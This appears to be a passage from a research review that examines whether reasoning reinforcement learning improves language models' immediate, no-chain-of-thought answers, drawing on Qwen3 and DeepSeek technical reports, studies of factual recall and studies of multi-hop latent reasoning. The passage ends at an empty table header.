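| Test | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after merging | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after merging | Non-thinking, after general RL |
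|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

General RL raised the non-thinking score on GPQA Diamond by about four points and lowered it on MMLU-Redux by one. The AIME score rose by 2.5 points, which corresponds to less than one of the 30 problems. The model improved more clearly at following instructions, with its non-thinking score on IFEval rising from 78.4% to 83.2%.

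None of these changes shows how reasoning RL affected non-thinking answers, because the published scores include no non-thinking results from before the RL or right after it. The first non-thinking scores come after the merging stage, when the model had already been trained on a new set of non-thinking examples.

The tests also let models write out their reasoning before answering, even in non-thinking mode. The developers allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens, and 38,912 on AIME, the same limits as in thinking mode. The long replies that Wang and colleagues measured suggest that the smaller Qwen3-8B does write out reasoning in non-thinking mode. On MMLU-Redux and GPQA Diamond, a model could name its option immediately or explain first, and the technical report does not give the reply lengths.

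LiveCodeBench had a stricter prompt in non-thinking mode, where the developers instructed the model to return only the program. They dropped this instruction for thinking mode. The instruction rules out a written plan before the code, but a program is still a long answer, and each line can build on earlier ones. None of the four tests required the model to give its result in its first tokens.

### Distillation in the smaller Qwen3 models

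The developers trained Qwen3-8B by distillation from larger Qwen3 models instead of through the four stages. They did the same for the other Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The small model first learned to imitate replies that larger models had written in both modes. It then generated its own replies, in either mode, and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each possible next token. This took much less compute than RL and worked better. The larger models had been through reasoning RL, so this training could pass on some of RL's effects to the small model, along with other things the larger models had learned.

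Any study that treats Qwen3-8B as a model with reasoning RL is therefore testing distillation. That includes comparisons with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Qwen's developers did create one closely matched pair while testing their method. They applied RL on mathematics and programming questions to a version of Qwen3-8B that had finished only the imitation step. RL is the only difference between the two versions, and it raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%. Further distillation of the same starting model, instead of RL, raised the score to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. But AIME scores this high come from thinking mode, and the technical report gives no non-thinking scores for the model before or after RL.

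### Separate instruct and thinking models

In July 2025, Qwen gave up the combined design and began to release separate Instruct and Thinking models under the name Qwen3-2507. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called this change a reversal of Qwen's approach in April.

In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Qwen team member Junyang Lin explains the change. The team had wanted a single model that could decide how long to think. But Lin writes that a good instruct model is rewarded for short, direct replies, while a good thinking model is rewarded for spending more tokens on hard problems. Both modes suffer unless developers choose the merged data very carefully. Many business customers also preferred a cheap, predictable instruct model. Merging may plausibly have affected Qwen3's non-thinking answers separately from RL, but the essay gives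 no measurements.

The 2507 models come in three sizes, each with an Instruct and a Thinking version. The Instruct version is a poor substitute for a model from before reasoning RL. Qwen describes it as an update of Qwen3's non-thinking mode, so it comes from a line of models that had already been trained with reasoning RL or distilled from models that had.

The Thinking version is also hard to test for immediate answers. According to FriendliAI's *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507*, the model supports only thinking mode, and its default template automatically opens a reasoning block. To get an immediate answer, a researcher has to close that block manually, which uses the model in a way it was not designed for.

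### Does Qwen3's lead over Qwen2.5 show that RL helped?

Qwen's documentation claims that Qwen3 in non-thinking mode surpasses the Qwen2.5 instruct models in areas such as mathematics. It is tempting to conclude that reasoning RL improved immediate answers. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Qwen3 without thinking scores higher than Qwen2.5.
2. Scores without thinking measure immediate answers.
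3. The two families were equally capable before their later training.
4. Reasoning RL is what sets their later training apart.
5. Therefore, reasoning RL improved immediate answers.

Qwen3 mostly scores higher than Qwen2.5. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B got 88.6% on MATH-500 and 31.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 84.6% and 18.8% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. There are a few exceptions among the small models. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly lower on GPQA Diamond than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

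Both families write out their solutions to mathematics problems, so at least those scores do not measure immediate answers. Qwen3-8B's lead on AIME could come entirely from its longer solutions.

The base models of the two families also differed in capability. The technical report includes their scores, so readers can compare Qwen3's lead before and after the later training.

| Test | Lead of Qwen3-8B over Qwen2.5-7B, base models | Same sizes, after later training | Lead of Qwen3-32B over Qwen2.5-32B, base models | Same sizes, after later training |
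|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 5.1 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPQA | 8.1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| MATH | 11.0 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Qwen3's leads over Qwen2.5 are in percentage points. The leads after later training compare Qwen3 in non-thinking mode with Qwen2.5's instruct models. On MMLU-Redux and MATH, Qwen3's lead was about the same before and after later training. On GPQA, the lead shrank for the smaller model and grew for the larger one. This fits the view that most of Qwen3's advantage on these tests comes from pretraining.

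The comparison is rough because the tests changed between the two stages. The base models' prompts included example questions, and the later GPQA and MATH scores come from the subsets GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. A four-point lead is also harder to achieve when both models score close to 90%. Still, a similar lead existed without RL, so the final lead cannot be credited to RL without explaining the earlier one.

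MMLU-Redux is the most relevant of the three tests for immediate answers because the base models probably answered it directly. The developers list written reasoning as part of the base-model test for GPQA and MATH but not for MMLU-Redux. Before any RL, Qwen3-8B's base model scored five points higher on MMLU-Redux than its Qwen2.5 counterpart.

Later training also differed in several ways besides reasoning RL. Qwen3-32B was trained on QwQ's solutions, on a large mixture of examples with and without thinking, and with general RL. Qwen3-8B learned from larger models and had no RL of its own.

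RL may have contributed to the lead along with everything else, and distillation may have passed on what the larger models learned through RL. But the scores would look much the same if RL had done nothing for immediate answers, or had slightly harmed them while better pretraining made up the loss. Comparing forced immediate answers from Qwen3-32B just before and just after its second stage would help settle the question.

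### The pairs compared

The table lists the model pairs from most to least closely matched. It leaves out comparisons between two modes of one model because both modes come after the reinforcement learning.

| Pair | Same base model? | What differs besides reasoning RL | Use for judging the effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base and R1-Zero | Yes | No other training; the RL also rewards a reasoning format | Best available, if the test separates format effects |
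| Qwen3-8B after imitation, with and without RL | Yes | No other training; the starting model has already learned from reasoning models | Good in principle, but no published non-thinking scores |
| V3 and R1 | Yes | Different supervised data and general RL; V3 also learned from an R1 model | Weak, and likely to understate an effect |
| V3-0324 and V3.1 without thinking | Nearly; V3.1 had 840 billion more tokens | New supervised data and other later training | Weak |
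| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B without thinking | No | Twice the pretraining data, supervised reasoning, merging of modes and general RL | Very weak |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B without thinking | No | Twice the pretraining data, a different size, and distillation in place of RL | None for direct effects of RL |

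## Knowledge questions before and after reasoning training

A model can answer a question such as "What is the capital of Poni Province?" immediately because it requires no intermediate steps. Several studies compare models with and without reasoning training on such questions, and most find the reasoning model more accurate. But in nearly all of these studies, the reasoning model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

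### Eight pairs of models

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang et al.) makes the broadest comparison, testing eight pairs of instruct and reasoning models on knowledge stored in their weights. Four pairs are Qwen models, two are DeepSeek models, and two are Kimi models from Moonshot AI.

The researchers used three tests. PopQA consists of open questions about people, places and creative works, many of them obscure, and the models answered a random 5,000 of these. In MedConceptsQA, the models choose which of four descriptions matches a medical code. IPC-Lookup, which the researchers wrote themselves, has 94 questions of the same kind about patent codes. Random guessing would score about 25% on the two multiple-choice tests.

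Each model answered every question three times, with up to 10,000 tokens per reply, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer. The table gives the results for a prompt that asked for only the final answer. In each cell, the instruct model's score comes first and the reasoning model's second.

| Pair | PopQA | Patent codes | Medical codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 / 38.6 | 30.0 / 35.0 | 37.9 / 48.2 |
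| Qwen3-8B | 20.5 / 23.7 | 26.6 / 29.8 | 33.8 / 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.1 / 28.8 | 30.9 / 42.6 | 39.8 / 49.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 42.9 / 49.4 | 37.2 / 45.7 | 54.2 / 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0 / 51.3 | 41.5 / 63.8 | 54.1 / 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, two modes | 42.9 / 42.9 | 46.8 / 47.9 | 52.6 / 79.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50.7 / 58.0 | 51.1 / 57.5 | 59.5 / 83.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 50.7 / 59.7 | 52.1 / 57.4 | 69.9 / 90.5 |

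The reasoning model scored higher in every case except V3.1 on PopQA, where the two modes tied. R1 led V3 by 23.7 percentage points on medical codes and by 8.3 on PopQA.

Some of the published figures conflict, though not in ways that change which model leads. The Qwen2.5-32B instruct model scored 25.2% on PopQA in the main results but 30.2% in an appendix. The higher figure would cut the reasoning model's lead from 13.4 points to 8.4. R1 scored 77.8% on medical codes by majority vote over three runs, but those runs averaged 83.0%, and a majority vote seldom scores so far below the average of its runs.

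Zhang and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the released models may combine several stages of training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL.

### Hidden reasoning under the "answer only" prompt

The "answer only" prompt shortened the reasoning models' final replies, but the models still reasoned before answering. According to an appendix, the researchers printed the models' internal reasoning instead of their final answers because those answers were short.

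One of the printed questions asks what code 57.95 means in ICD-9, a standard list of medical codes. V3 replied with only the letter A, the option for a procedure that relieves pressure in the eye. R1 wrote that codes 55 to 59 cover the urinary system, that 57.9 covers other operations on the bladder, and that 57.95 is the replacement of a urinary catheter. It then rejected the other three options one by one and chose B, the correct answer. Only V3 answered immediately, so the gap between their scores combines any effect of training with the effect of writing out reasoning before answering.

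V3.1's thinking and non-thinking modes share the same weights, yet the thinking mode scored 26.8 points higher on medical codes. Writing out reasoning before answering can therefore produce a large gap without any difference in training. This gap is slightly larger than R1's lead over V3 on the same test, so R1 could have that lead even if its immediate answers were no better than V3's.

PopQA fits this account less well. V3.1's two modes tied on it and stayed within 0.2 points of each other under two other prompts, while R1 scored 8.3 points higher than V3. The tie is surprising because Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning improved factual recall in all three hybrid models they tested. V3.1 may have reasoned very little on these questions, or the thinking setting may not have taken effect. The study does not report the length of V3.1's reasoning, which would help settle this.

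The instruct models did not always answer immediately either. On a question about another medical code, the instruct version of Qwen3-235B-A22B wrote an interpretation of the code before choosing an option, despite the instruction.

A second prompt, which the researchers call chain-of-thought, asked for an explanation as well as an answer. But its template put "Answer:" before "Explanation:", and the instruct models followed that order in the printed examples, so their answers were still immediate.

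V3 nevertheless scored 63.2% on medical codes with this prompt, compared with 54.1% when asked for the answer only. If V3 usually kept to the template, the wording of the prompt alone raised its immediate accuracy by nine points. The prompt also described V3 as a medical research assistant, which may have helped. A difference of a few points between two models can easily come from a prompt that suits one of them better.

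### V3 and V3.1 without thinking

In the same results, the comparison between V3 and V3.1's non-thinking mode is more useful for judging immediate answers. Both answered the "answer only" prompt without a reasoning block, and V3.1 had been trained to reason at length in its other mode.

| Test | V3, answer only | V3.1 non-thinking, answer only | V3, guided steps | V3.1 non-thinking, guided steps |
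|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 43.0 | 42.9 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Patent codes | 41.5 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| Medical codes | 54.1 | 52.6 | 71.7 | 78.5 |

A third prompt, reported in the "guided steps" columns, had the models write out what they knew before answering. On medical codes, V3.1 scored 6.8 points higher than V3 with this prompt and 1.5 points lower when both were asked for only the answer. On PopQA, the two models were level with either prompt.

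The patent test is too small to show whether V3.1 improved. One question is worth about 1.1 points, so its 5.3-point lead over V3 is a matter of five questions, 44 right answers instead of 39. A score of 44 out of 94 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 57%. The gap of 1.1 points between V3.1's own two modes is a single question. (The Qwen2.5-32B scores on this test are all whole percentages, which 94 questions cannot produce, so that pair probably answered a version with 100 questions.)

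By contrast, R1 answered 21 more questions correctly than V3 on the patent test. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the two models' correct answers overlapped as little as their scores allow.

PopQA is much more precise because it has 5,000 questions. The difference between two scores near 43% is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the comparison rules out a large change in V3.1's accuracy there. Reasoning RL could still have had an effect, because other differences between the two models' training could have offset a loss or hidden a gain. Still, this pair gives no sign that immediate recall improved along with written recall.

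### Guided recall

The third prompt tests whether the instruct models lack the knowledge or have it but fail to retrieve it. For a medical or patent code, the prompt instructs the model to recall the code's general category and structure, assess each option and then choose. For PopQA, it instructs the model to identify the type of fact, recall what it knows and then answer.

With this prompt, V3's score on medical codes rose from 54.1% to 71.7%, while R1's rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%, so the gap shrank from 23.7 points to 7.5. On PopQA, V3 caught up with R1, and both scored 56.9%. The share of medical questions that Kimi-K2.5's instruct version got wrong in all three runs fell from 29% to 6%.

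The prompt contains no medical facts, so V3 must already have stored much of the knowledge it needed. Zhang and colleagues base their view that RL teaches models to navigate existing knowledge, rather than teaching them new facts, partly on this result. Consistent with this view, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* estimates that leading models can access 10–20% of facts only through thinking.

The code 57.95 shows why a written step helps so much on this test. The wrong options concern the eye, a joint and the heart, so a model can pick the right one just by recalling that 57 means the bladder. After writing "bladder", the model only has to match it to an option. To answer immediately, it must recall the meaning and match it in one forward pass.

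The guided recall prompt improved V3's answers by having it write before answering, which R1 already did unprompted. Guided recall is therefore good evidence about stored knowledge but weak evidence about immediate answers.

### Retrieval depth

If reasoning models are better at navigating a hierarchy, their advantage should grow with the number of steps. To test this, the researchers asked V3 and R1 for the nearest category that contains two given patent codes. They defined depth as the total number of steps up from the two codes to that category.

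For example, A47L 5/24 is directly under A47L 5/22, while A47L 5/30 is under 5/28, which is under 5/22. The answer is 5/22, at a depth of three.

The main score, called the path score here, measures how well a model recalls the path. It is the average of F1 and an order score. F1 combines the share of listed categories that are correct with the share of correct categories that the model listed. The order score is the share of the true path that appears in the right order. If a model left 5/28 out of the second path above and listed only 5/22, its F1 would be 0.67, its order score 0.5 and its path score 0.58.

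V3 did better at depth two, with a path score of 0.865 to R1's 0.725. R1 led from depth four onward, by 0.107 at depth six. V3's final answers were also more accurate at shallow depths and R1's at greater depths, but R1's lead did not keep growing. A larger test used 100 questions per level on the categories of DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. It showed a similar but weaker pattern, with V3 ahead by 0.083 at depth two and R1 by 0.054 at depth six.

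The patent version has only 20 questions at each depth, so one question changes the accuracy by five points. The crossover appears in both tests, so it is more convincing than the exact size of any gap. A model has to write out a path to earn a path score, so the results concern written recall. Still, R1's weaker result at depth two suggests that its training did not improve every kind of recall.

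### RL on unseen facts

Because the released pairs cannot isolate the effect of RL, Zhang and colleagues also trained models themselves. They took the instruct versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B and looked for PopQA questions that each model got wrong in all three attempts.

They then divided these questions by how often the subject and answer appeared close together in Dolma, a large public collection of text. For Qwen3-8B, the training set had 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, so the model had probably never had a chance to learn the answers. The test set had 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. The two sets covered different relations. The training questions were about directors, screenwriters, genres, producers and authors, while nearly half of the test questions were about composers.

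| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on the 208 test questions |
|---|---|
| SFT on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses, collected once | 2.40% |
| The same, with new responses collected throughout | 9.62% |
| GRPO on responses collected once | 3.37% |
| GRPO with new responses every pass through the data | 7.69% |
| GRPO with new responses before every update | 10.1% |

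The larger model scored 7.05% after GRPO and 0.64% after SFT. The original models scored zero because the researchers had selected questions those models got wrong. A few right answers could therefore appear by luck on a new attempt, but luck would have helped the SFT models too.

Qwen3-8B answered 21 questions correctly after RL and 2 after SFT, and the 95% confidence intervals (about 7–15% and 0.3–3.4%) do not overlap. Training with GRPO led to only one more correct answer than SFT on continually renewed responses did. Continual practice on the model's own responses therefore seems to matter more than GRPO's comparison between good and bad responses.

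It is unclear whether the RL-trained models answered immediately. SFT trained models to produce a bare answer, whereas RL allowed responses of up to 10,000 tokens and gave full reward if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model could therefore learn to write down related facts or several guesses before settling on an answer, and this extra writing could account for some of the gap between RL and SFT.

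The gain could also come from better guessing. The models had probably never seen the training facts, so RL could mostly have rewarded lucky guesses. The test set includes 25 questions about occupations, religions, sports and countries, which a model can often guess. Results for each relation, along with response lengths, would show how much of the gain was recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) avoids the first problem by applying RL to factual questions that the model must answer without written reasoning, but this training differs from reasoning RL.

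### Internal changes and distilled models

Zhang and colleagues also examined how later training changed Qwen2.5-32B's internal activations. They gave the model's base, instruct, reasoning and distilled versions 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements of the matching facts. At each layer, they recorded each version's activation vector at the last token and measured its similarity to the base model's, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

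The reasoning model's average similarity was 0.950 for questions and 0.961 for statements. The researchers take this as a sign that training changed how the model processes questions more than how it represents facts. This is relevant to immediate answers because the model computes the first token of its reply from its state at the end of the question.

But the instruct model showed almost the same difference (0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements), so the pattern is not specific to reasoning training. A change in this state also does not show whether the answer became more or less accurate.

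The distilled model, which was trained on R1's responses, changed the most, with similarities of 0.808 and 0.892. It scored 37.5% on medical codes under the "answer only" prompt, about the same as the instruct model and well below the reasoning model's 48.2%. The researchers read 40 of its wrong responses to the guided prompt. In 80% of them, the model used phrases such as "wait" but never really changed its first answer.

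The base model scored 22.1% under the "answer only" prompt, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 40.4% with guided steps. It had no training in following instructions, so format probably explains much of the low score.

### Emptied reasoning blocks

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt came closer to measuring immediate answers. They forced three open reasoning models to begin their replies with an empty reasoning block, and asked them trivia questions from TriviaQA and real Google search queries from Natural Questions. A separate language model extracted one answer from each reply, which the researchers checked against the accepted answers.

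| Model | TriviaQA, emptied block | TriviaQA, normal reasoning | Natural Questions, emptied block | Natural Questions, normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Emptying the reasoning block lowered accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 0.6 to 14.9 points. The small distilled model hardly benefited from reasoning.

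The prompt did not forbid models from working through a problem in the reply, and Olmo's score of 71.6% on competition-level mathematics with an emptied block suggests that it did so. Olmo is less likely to have done this on trivia, but a reply that opened with related facts would still have counted.

There are no matching scores from before the models were trained to reason. Ma and Hewitt's second experiment could have provided a before-and-after comparison. They trained gpt-oss-20b with RL on TriviaQA, rewarding correct answers given after reasoning, but then tested it only with reasoning on.

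| gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA | Emptied block | Normal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL on TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% |
| After RL on TriviaQA | Not tested | 70.0% |

There are hints that the missing score might have risen. When Ma and Hewitt read questions that only the trained model got right, they found that it often gave the answer earlier in its reasoning instead of reasoning more deeply. When asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model went back and forth before naming the wrong author. The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling", which is effectively an immediate answer. However, Ma and Hewitt chose these examples from the trained model's successes, and its average reasoning on TriviaQA grew from 94 tokens to 107.

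The experiment also shows how much a score can depend on the format of the answer. When replies had to match an accepted answer exactly, accuracy rose 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but under more lenient scoring it rose 9.9 points. Much of the larger gain came from the model learning to state its answer as a bare phrase.

Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b to answer immediately by fine-tuning it on TriviaQA questions followed directly by their answers. The best version got about 26% right, far below the original model's 45.2% with an emptied block, although the scoring differed slightly.

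### SimpleQA scores for V3 and R1

SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, which OpenAI chose to be hard for GPT-4. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 24.9% for V3 and 30.1% for R1. R1 could write up to 32,768 tokens before it finished answering, so its higher score reflects written reasoning as well as training.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found a similar gap in a separate test, where V3 scored 23.8% and R1 scored 28.5%. On TriviaQA, V3 scored 76.8% and R1 scored 79.0%. They also tested Qwen3-32B with reasoning off and on, and its TriviaQA score rose from 61.1% to 65.1%. Turning reasoning on can therefore produce a gain as large as R1's without further training.

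R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, about the same as R1. DeepSeek published no matching score for V3-Base, so even the closely matched pair of V3-Base and R1-Zero cannot be used to measure how RL affected factual recall.

Reasoning training has not raised every factual score, even when the model can write out its reasoning before answering. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1 scored 63.7%, below V3's 68.0%. R1 had scored 66.9% before the last stage of RL, which also rewarded safety, so more frequent refusals may explain part of the drop. The Decoder reports that a later update, R1-0528, raised R1's score on GPQA Diamond from 71.5% to 81.0% but lowered its SimpleQA score from 30.1% to 27.8%.

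*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that R1 gave false answers more often than V3 on three other tests of factual reliability. Of 200 errors classified by cause on one of these tests, most came from incorrect steps in the written reasoning. A model that answers immediately writes no reasoning and could not make those errors, so this result does not predict less accurate immediate answers.

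### Base models and their RL-only versions

Yao and colleagues also tested three models trained with RL from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. Each is better matched to its base model than R1 is to V3.

| Base model and RL-only version | SimpleQA, before / after | TriviaQA, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-Base and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 / 1.8 | 45.4 / 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 / 5.9 | 54.5 / 34.4 |
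| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 / 5.9 | 64.1 / 58.5 |

All three models did worse on TriviaQA after RL, even though they could reason before answering. Yao and colleagues found that the RL-only models tended to get stuck repeating the same line of thought and sometimes gave final answers that did not match their reasoning. Either problem can make a model fail on a fact it still knows, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that RL erased knowledge.

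The prompts may also have contributed. The researchers gave the base models three example questions with answers to show them the format, and put the same examples in the prompts of models that needed a chat template. R1 does worse with such examples, and other reasoning models may too.

Testing the RL-trained versions without their reasoning would distinguish between these explanations. If MiMo-7B-RL-Zero recovered most of its base model's 45.4% on TriviaQA, its written reasoning would be causing the drop. If it stayed near 15.5%, its immediate recall would have worsened too, or it would be failing to follow the format.

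### DeepSeek-V4 before and after later training

The closest comparison of immediate factual accuracy before and after training comes from two newer models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives SimpleQA-Verified scores for their base models, and DeepSeek also published scores for the finished models in each of their three modes.

| Version | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, with 25 examples | 30.1 | 55.2 |
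| Finished model, no thinking | 23.1 | 45.0 |
| Finished model, high thinking | 28.9 | 46.2 |
| Finished model, maximum thinking | 34.1 | 57.9 |

Without thinking, the finished models scored 7.0 and 10.2 points below their base models, which is more than chance would explain on 1,000 questions. If both versions answered immediately, this suggests that later training made immediate recall worse.

Several other differences could also explain the results. DeepSeek gave the base models 25 examples of good answers and scored their answers by exact match, but it lists the finished models' results as single-attempt accuracy. It also released the base models with more precise weights than the finished ones.

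A chat model may also decline to answer when it is unsure, while a base model that has just read 25 questions with answers will almost always answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off got 23.0% of SimpleQA right and had a hallucination rate of 37.5%, which appears to leave about 40% of the questions unanswered. Turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking cut its hallucination rate by 47.1 points, to 30.0%, but also lowered its accuracy by half a point, so it seems to have declined more questions without recalling more facts.

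V4-Pro's score in high thinking mode supports this kind of explanation. It was only 1.2 points above the non-thinking score and still well below the base model's. If the later training had harmed only immediate recall, thinking should have recovered more of the loss.

Even a real decline would be hard to attribute to reasoning RL, because DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with SFT and RL, then used distillation to combine their abilities in the finished model. To narrow down the cause, researchers could give both versions the same 25 examples, force each reply to begin with an answer, and score all the replies the same way.

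### Forcing R1 to answer

A similar test could be run on R1. DeepSeek's own online service lets a user write the opening of the model's reply, and *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes how to use this to make R1 answer without reasoning. The researchers supplied "The answer is:" and R1 completed the sentence immediately. On a mathematics problem whose answer is 211, it consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25.

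None of the studies above used this method to compare V3 and R1 on factual questions. The same opening would work for PopQA, and on medical codes a single letter would be enough. V3's existing scores of 43.0% and 54.1% give a rough idea of what to expect. For a fair comparison, though, V3 would need the same opening, because a change of prompt may have moved its score on medical codes by nine points.

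## Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question requires a model to recall one fact and use it to find the next. To answer immediately, the model has to complete every lookup before its first token, so these questions test what it can work out in a forward pass as well as what it remembers. Some recent models are far better at this than older ones. But no published test seems to compare immediate multi-hop answers from the same model before and after reasoning RL.

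### Two lookups in one forward pass

One example from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. If a model first writes "86", it then only has to recall the element with that number. To answer immediately, a model has to retrieve 86 in its earlier layers and use it to look up radon in later ones. Researchers call the 86 a bridge entity because it connects the two facts without appearing in the question.

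A model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. For example, if it stores Tesla's age at death around layer 20 and the chemical elements around layer 10, it retrieves the number 86 too late to look up the element with that atomic number. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if facts were spread evenly across the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time.

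A model can also answer correctly without taking both steps. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. The model may give that answer without working out the year, either because it associates Johansson with the United States, since a lot of text mentions them together, or because it guesses a common answer to questions about countries.

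### Removing the shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built 7,232 two-hop questions designed to rule out these shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora and discarded any question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document. To catch guesses, they also gave each model the question without the name, as in "the year the person was born", and excluded any correct answer the model could still give. They also excluded replies in which the model wrote out the bridge. The score is the share of correct answers among the remaining questions for which the model knows both single facts.

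| Bridge entity | Questions in the set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge. GPT-4o scored 92.8% overall when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers suspect that models do well on countries because pretraining text often presents facts about a country together.

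The models scored about three times as high on a similar set without these precautions. In an older set of two-hop questions, 85% of the starting names and answers appeared together in a single public corpus.

Some of this ability develops before any RL. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 7B, a model with public training data, at 557 pretraining checkpoints. They found 110 questions for which the model could recall both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some stage, and in 12 of those cases it learned the individual facts before it could combine them.

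### Invented facts

Nobody can search all the text used to train a commercial model. Balesni, Korbak and Evans avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on 693 chains such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. They then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

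The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. Forcing Llama to store the first fact of each chain in earlier layers than the second did not help. Neither did an extra training signal that pushed a middle layer to represent the entity linking the two facts.

The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers trained Llama on a fictional person's favorite programming language and then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled the invented fact over 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first. This is strong evidence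 of real two-hop reasoning, because no document could have linked the fictional person to the answer. The paper's first version was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, but the later version reports more mixed results.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models fail because the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches a model to produce "Hay", but finding Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, possibly in a different internal form. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model then reads it as an ordinary token. The researchers do not explain why the models do much better when one of the two facts is real.

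Pretraining data may be part of the explanation. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models recalled single facts with up to 97% accuracy but scored about 1% on two-hop questions. When the researchers added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but it stayed at 1–2% for everyone else. The study did not test RL, and its largest model had only 774 million parameters. Still, the result means that two models could differ greatly on two-hop questions just because they were pretrained on different text.

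### Greenblatt's two- to four-hop questions

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Ryan Greenblatt, January 2026) tests newer models on real facts. Its questions start with a fact that gives a number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. A template uses that number to pick out an element, a US state by its order of joining the union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. Further templates ask for a fact about the result, such as a state's flower or an actor's year of birth.

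One three-hop question asks for the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union matches Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, Nebraska was the 37th state, and its flower is goldenrod. Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. He also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

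As a check, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered the questions with reasoning on and got 96.8% right. It also recalled 99.7% of the single facts. In the main test, a model had to answer immediately, and a reply was marked wrong if any text came before the answer, apart from a few stock openings such as "Answer:".

Greenblatt tested the models with and without filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question.

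| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
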